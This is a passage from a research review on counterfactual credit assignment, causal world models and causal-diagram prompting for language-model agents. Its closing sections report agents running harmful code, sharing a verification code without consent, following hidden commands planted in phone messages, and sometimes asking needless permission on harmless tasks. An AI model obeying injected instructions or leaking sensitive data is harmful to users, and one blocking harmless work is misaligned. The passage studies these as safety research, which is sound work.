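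Four of these critics predicted the team's return well, with an R² of about 0.9, but their credit estimates for single actions were 9 to 42 times as large as replay measured. A critic is trained only on the results of actions that agents took, so a good fit to those results does not determine the values of other actions. Replay also has limits, since Moghaddasi could not establish the correct order of an agent's 20 actions for the one critic tested with 256 replays per action.

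### Credit among language-model agents

Language-model agents often take many steps, or exchange messages with one another, before receiving a single reward. Because most of their actions are text, researchers can restore a conversation to an earlier point, change one contribution and run the rest again.

One way to construct the alternative is to remove an agent. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, train a Thinker that writes out reasoning and a Solver that gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's score when working alone. They sample the solo run separately, so it doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote and is a valid baseline by the argument above. The Solver's credit can't be calculated this way, because removing the Solver leaves no answer to score.

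For four models, this credit raised accuracy on the MATH500 mathematics problems by 1 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward. Results elsewhere were mixed. On the AMC23 problems, one model improved from 42.5 to 52.5 per cent and another fell from 57.5 to 45. The method also needed extra calls to the answer-checking program, so the two methods did not have equal computing budgets.

C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), compares alternative messages that the same agent might have written. It samples several messages, runs the rest of the team to the end after each one, and compares each message's average reward with that of the others. In a two-agent team with four runs per message, its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 fresh runs. The correlation between two such references was 0.73, and a critic trained on the same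 data had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference.

Training with C3 gave a score of 82.8 per cent on MATH500, compared with 74.5 per cent for a method that gives every message in a run the same credit. In a second experiment with longer outputs, C3 used 120 million training tokens, against 192 million for a critic-based method, because it regenerates only the messages that follow the changed one. But its credit becomes less reliable in some longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the runs for the opening message into two halves and used each half to rank the possible messages. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in the two-agent team and 0.01 in a chain of ten agents. The opening agent in the long chain only restates the problem, so its possible messages differ little in value.

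Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent changes what later agents read, which shifts all the credit at that point by an amount that doesn't shrink with more runs. The shift is the same for every message the agent could have written, so it doesn't bias the policy gradient, but it makes the credit a poor guide to which agent contributed more.

### Same luck or fresh runs

C3 draws new randomness after each replacement, so it estimates the average effect of an intervention, although the paper calls the result a counterfactual. A true counterfactual would keep the background variables of the original run, as the abduction step requires.

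Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, do this for agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The search tool and the grader are deterministic, so the only randomness is in how the model picks its words. Their method, TWICE, picks them with the Gumbel-max mechanism and labels each piece of noise by turn, line and position. It then replaces one turn and reuses the original noise in all later turns. The researchers know the mechanism because they built the sampler, whereas in the sepsis study Gumbel-max was an assumption about how patients respond.

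Using the same noise in both runs makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a decision succeeds 55 per cent of the time and its alternative 45 per cent. If the runs are independent, the decision succeeds and the alternative fails in about 30 per cent of comparisons, and the reverse happens in about 20 per cent. If the runs share the same noise and the decision succeeds whenever the alternative does, the decision does better in 10 per cent of comparisons and never does worse.

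In the experiments, sharing the noise reduced the proportion of credits with the wrong sign from 21.7 to 6.9 per cent. Giving every step the same score produced an average accuracy on seven question sets of 37.4 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 42.0 per cent for one with 7 billion. TWICE raised these figures to 42.7 and 46.5 per cent, but generated 1.7 times as many tokens. Another method that used fresh noise and as many tokens as TWICE reached 40.3 and 44.3 per cent, though TWICE also selected the steps to test more carefully.

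Surio and colleagues prove that the expected credit is the same with shared or fresh noise. Experiments with fresh runs can therefore identify the expected credit needed for training, and sharing the noise mainly reduces the number of runs required.

| Method | What changes | What happens afterwards | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire difference rewards | one agent's firefighting in one step | same random draw | true counterfactual |
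| TWICE | one turn | same sampling noise | true counterfactual |
| COMA | one agent's action | critic's prediction | estimated average |
| Removing the Thinker | one agent | fresh run | average over runs |
| C3 | one message | fresh runs | average over runs |

Background variables are easy to miss when restoring an environment from a saved state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference.

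Feeding a transcript back into a language model can also slightly change the model's internal numbers. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) studied words where the model had a close second choice. Re-feeding changed the sign of a word's credit (positive, negative or zero) 14 to 28 percentage points more often than repeating an exact replay did. These errors averaged about zero, so they matter more for claims about particular words than for training. The errors disappeared with software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on how requests are grouped.

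### Finding the step that caused a failure

Developers use the same kind of replay to find out why an agent failed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) resamples one step from the agent's own policy, runs the agent forward several times, and measures how the probability of failure changes.

When a failure needs two mistakes, testing one step at a time assigns too much blame in total, because correcting either mistake prevents the failure and each one therefore gets the full blame. Shah corrects this with the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. In an artificial test where two steps shared the blame equally, this method gave them 0.44 and 0.45. It would give 1.5 points each to two drones that photograph the same three sites, whereas their difference rewards are both 0.

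*CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as a cause of the failure if any of several proposed corrections to it leads to success. This can mistake luck for a cause, because a failed run may succeed when rerun unchanged. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, therefore compares each correction with a rerun of the original action. In 30 failed household tasks in a text-based simulation, corrected actions succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than reruns. But selecting the step to correct by the model's confidence or by a credit score did only 3.3 points better than selecting it at random (interval −2.1 to 13.3).

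Zhang also measured the effects of 172 steps twice, using 27,520 runs in total. The two sets of estimates had an ordinary correlation of 0.74 but a rank correlation of only 0.33. So even with 16 runs per action, repeating the measurement may produce quite a different list of the most harmful steps.

### Reward models that ignore length and style

Comparisons with an alternative can also improve the reward rule. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. If people's preferred answers tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length. Ideally, the reward model would be counterfactually invariant to length and style, meaning that an answer's score would not change if only its length or style had been different.

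Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe Crome, a training method with this aim. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Training also includes pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and labelled as a tie. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so the reward model learns to give no credit for their remaining differences, such as length and formatting.

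The reward model assigns a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)) to answer A₁ being better than answer A₂, where s₁ and s₂ are their scores. For a tie, the target probability is 0.5, which the model can reach only by giving both answers the same score.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models choose the better answer, Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4 per cent over standard methods, with gains of up to 13.2 per cent on safety questions and 7.2 per cent on reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues say that their rewrites only approximate true counterfactuals. For example, a rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. The ties on unrelated questions are meant to offset this, but they don't guarantee that length won't raise the reward when an answer is relevant.

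## Whether agents have the causal knowledge these methods need

Counterfactual reward functions, harm penalties and path-specific objectives all require a causal model, and so far the agent or its designer has usually had one. In the framework of Bareinboim and colleagues, the environment is a complete SCM, but the agent has only a simpler representation, such as a causal graph. A designer can draw that graph for a clinic or a gridworld, but not for everything a general-purpose agent might encounter, so such an agent would have to learn its causal model. Two theorems give conditions under which a sufficiently competent agent must have learned one.

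### Coping with changed environments

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision to maximise a known utility function. The utility depends on the decision and on environment variables, some of which the agent may not see. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The decision does not affect any environment variable that affects the utility. Labelling an X-ray meets this condition, but treating the patient does not.
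- The best policy depends on how the environment variables are distributed.
- The agent performs well after every "local intervention", which replaces a variable's value v with some function f(v), and after every random mixture of such interventions. It knows which change has occurred but cannot practise in the changed environment.

If the agent's policy is optimal after each of these changes, its choices determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the utility, except in a set of environments of measure zero. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, its choices determine an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.

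The proof uses the agent's choices as measurements. Suppose a program labels hospital patients as high or low risk of a complication, scoring 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. An analyst wants to find p, the probability of the complication among patients who take a certain drug. The analyst tells the program about a ward where a random share q of the patients took the drug and the rest swallowed a toxin that always causes the complication. The probability of the complication in this ward is qp + (1 − q). If p is below one half, the best label changes from "high" to "low" at

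q = 1 / (2(1 − p)).

If the program switches at q = 0.625, p is 0.2. The analyst can repeat this for patients who do not take the drug. If the two probabilities differ, the drug affects the complication. The general proof finds such switching points for every relevant variable.

Passive records of two variables generally cannot show which one causes the other. The theorem therefore implies that, without other data or further assumptions, no training method can guarantee that a program trained on such records will perform well after every change.

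### Pursuing many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goal. It defines a world model as an estimate of the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see, and its transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other.

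A goal of depth n is a sequence of n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 201, the error is at most 0.053.

The proof again uses the point where the agent switches its choice. Suppose a robot must push a stiff door 100 times and can choose between two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. A competent robot pursues the more likely goal. If it switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 30, the door opens on about 30 per cent of pushes.

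This argument applies only to goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach in the next step, its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

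*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent's average regret be low, and allows the agent to act at random. It also covers environments that the agent cannot fully observe, as does *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). In such environments, having the agent bet for or against an event may show only whether the event is more likely than not. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance at which the agent starts to prefer the lottery is an estimate of the event's probability. With K evenly spaced chances and an average regret of δ̄, the estimate's expected squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

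### What competence leaves undetermined

These theorems recover knowledge of interventions, the second of Pearl's three layers. Nayebi proves that even exact transition probabilities do not, in general, determine counterfactuals that compare the next states under two different actions. They do so only when the state and action completely determine the next state.

For example, an agent that maximises recoveries without seeing patients' ages would make the same choices in the original clinic and its rival. Its success therefore doesn't show whether it could answer the question about the patient who did not recover.

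In Richens and Everitt's setting, the risk label does not affect the patient, so anyone who knows the patient's condition and the scoring rule can work out one kind of counterfactual, namely the score the other label would have received.

This does not extend to the effects of the drug. Suppose 20 per cent of patients have the complication with the drug and 40 per cent without it. Of those who took the drug and had the complication, anywhere from none to all might have had it anyway. Whatever that proportion is, the best labels would be the same in every ward. If a gene and the drug together determined exactly who has the complication, a program that also coped with changes to the gene would have to encode the proportion. But if any randomness remained, the proportion could again be uncertain.

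Counterfactual reward functions have the same difficulty, as the example of the user's slip showed, because the agent's actions affect what the user does.

Richens and Everitt suggest that causal models extracted from capable agents could support methods built on formal definitions of harm. But their theorem does not guarantee that an agent knows enough to apply the counterfactual definition, because survival rates alone do not determine how many patients a treatment such as drug B harms. The 2025 paper includes the caveat that simulating counterfactual trajectories requires "additional structural assumptions".

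Training an agent directly on a counterfactual objective would not remove the need for these assumptions. Someone has to score the agent's answers, but nobody can observe the hypothetical result outside a replayable simulation. The agent would therefore learn whatever mechanism the designer used to calculate the scores.

Inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour has a similar limit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds that hold for every SCM compatible with an AI system's behaviour. It applies this approach to how harmful or fair the system believes its own decisions are.

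### Replaying the same episode

Given a scene and an action, many recent world models generate a video of a plausible continuation. Generating one video for each of two actions does not answer a counterfactual question, because the videos may also differ in things the action could not have changed.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses the example of a robot grasping an object from a different direction. The new grasp should change how the object moves, but not its mass or friction. A model therefore needs the abduction step, which infers these background conditions from the original episode so that they can be held fixed. Without this step, the paper argues, the result is "only conditional generation with causal language attached". If the data don't determine the answer, the paper recommends that the model report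 bounds or uncertainty instead of a single imagined sequence.

*Look Back* describes two ways to build a model that edits a recorded episode. If a simulator can repeat the same random events under different actions, developers can train the model on pairs of outcomes that share those events. Otherwise, they can train an ordinary diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in small steps. They run it backwards on the frame that actually followed to get the noise that would have produced it, then run it forwards from that noise with a different action to get the counterfactual frame.

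The researchers tried the second method on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which a running dinosaur jumps or ducks to avoid obstacles. The obstacles do not depend on the player's actions, so they should stay the same in the edited frame. The second method's error in the imagined obstacles was 2.34, compared with 9.57 for an ordinary world model.

They then used the imagined results as baselines for training a player. Over 15 training runs, players trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8 per cent of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9 per cent with the ordinary model. The ordinary model's figure had a standard deviation of 14 points, so a few bad runs may account for much of the gap.

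An agent can use counterfactuals to train its policy without knowing the true causal mechanism. *Look Back* proves that exact counterfactuals from any SCM that matches the transition probabilities give an unbiased policy gradient, and that the choice among these SCMs affects only the noise in the updates. A counterfactual reward function requires more causal knowledge, because the choice of mechanism can change which action scores best. A world model that works well for training may therefore still give an agent the wrong goal.

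### Separating recall from computation

Language models can learn causal facts from text as well as from acting. In 2024, Richens and Everitt noted that large models had reached state-of-the-art accuracy on causal reasoning benchmarks, but that researchers disagreed about whether the models were reasoning causally. A model that has read that smoking causes cancer can answer many questions about smoking by recalling that fact, without any causal reasoning.

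A better test would use a causal model that the language model could not have read about. Changing the coefficient in the clinic's equations from 0.1 to 0.2 would produce such a model, in which treatment 1 works only for patients younger than 0.2. A patient who took treatment 1 and did not recover must be aged between 0.2 and 0.8. Treatment 0 works for those younger than 0.4, so the probability that it would have cured this patient is 0.2/0.6, or one third.

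A wrong answer of 0.2 to this question would suggest that the model had recalled the original example, while a wrong answer of 0.4, the recovery rate if everyone received treatment 0, would suggest that it had skipped the abduction step.

A second version of the question would provide the records and the trial results but not the equations. The correct answer would then be a range from one third to two thirds. If a model gave a single number without stating an assumption, its answer would be more precise than the data support.

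Training on text can teach a model more than recall. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment with a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered this representation, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. But Othello involves no chance, so the experiment does not show how a language model would handle hidden randomness.

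### Drawing a diagram before acting

Developers can also ask a language model to write down its causal knowledge before it acts. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a model draw a causal influence diagram of its task, with utility nodes for helpfulness and safety. A program checks the diagram for structural errors such as loops. The agent then receives the diagram as text, with instructions to consider the consequences of each action. The model can revise the diagram after each step.

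The tests of the method used four models released in 2024. One benchmark, RedCode-Exec, has 4,050 cases in which an agent receives harmful code or a request to write it. The table compares the diagrams with a prompt that told the agent to look for risks and put safety first. All figures are percentages of cases.

| Model | Refused, safety prompt | Refused, diagram | Harm done, safety prompt | Harm done, diagram |
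|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.8 | 46.9 | 54.2 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.0 | 48.2 | 45.7 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.3 | 50.7 | 42.9 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.3 | 34.8 | 59.9 | 52.1 |

Every model became safer, but harmful code still succeeded in at least a third of cases.

The largest improvement came on MobileSafetyBench, where agents operate a simulated phone. With the diagram, GPT-4o refused 80 per cent of the high-risk tasks, about three times as many as with a prompt that asked it to list safety concerns first. In one task, the user asked the agent to share the latest message, which contained a verification code. The agent asked for consent when it had the diagram, but with the other prompt it noted that such information was sensitive and shared the message anyway.

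Revising the diagram mattered most when a risk appeared partway through a task. Without revisions, GPT-4o's refusal rate on the phone tasks fell from 80 to 37 per cent. On RedCode-Exec, where the danger is usually visible from the start, it fell by only half a percentage point.

The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. With it, some agents also completed up to 14 per cent fewer harmless phone tasks because they asked for permission before reading messages.

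These results measure refusals and harm, not whether the diagrams were correct. The diagrams contain no equations or probabilities, so an agent could not use them to compute a counterfactual. The improvement may come partly from the extra reasoning and the repeated attention to safety. On RedCode-Exec, GPT-4o did equally well when the smaller GPT-4o-mini drew its diagrams, so the details of the diagram may matter little there.

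An attacker's instructions can also introduce errors into a diagram. In ten phone tasks, a message or post contained hidden commands for the agent. GPT-4o resisted seven of these attacks with the diagram and one without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted one with it and none without, and Qwen2.5-72B resisted three either way. Hahm and colleagues found that Gemini and Qwen sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams in response to the commands.
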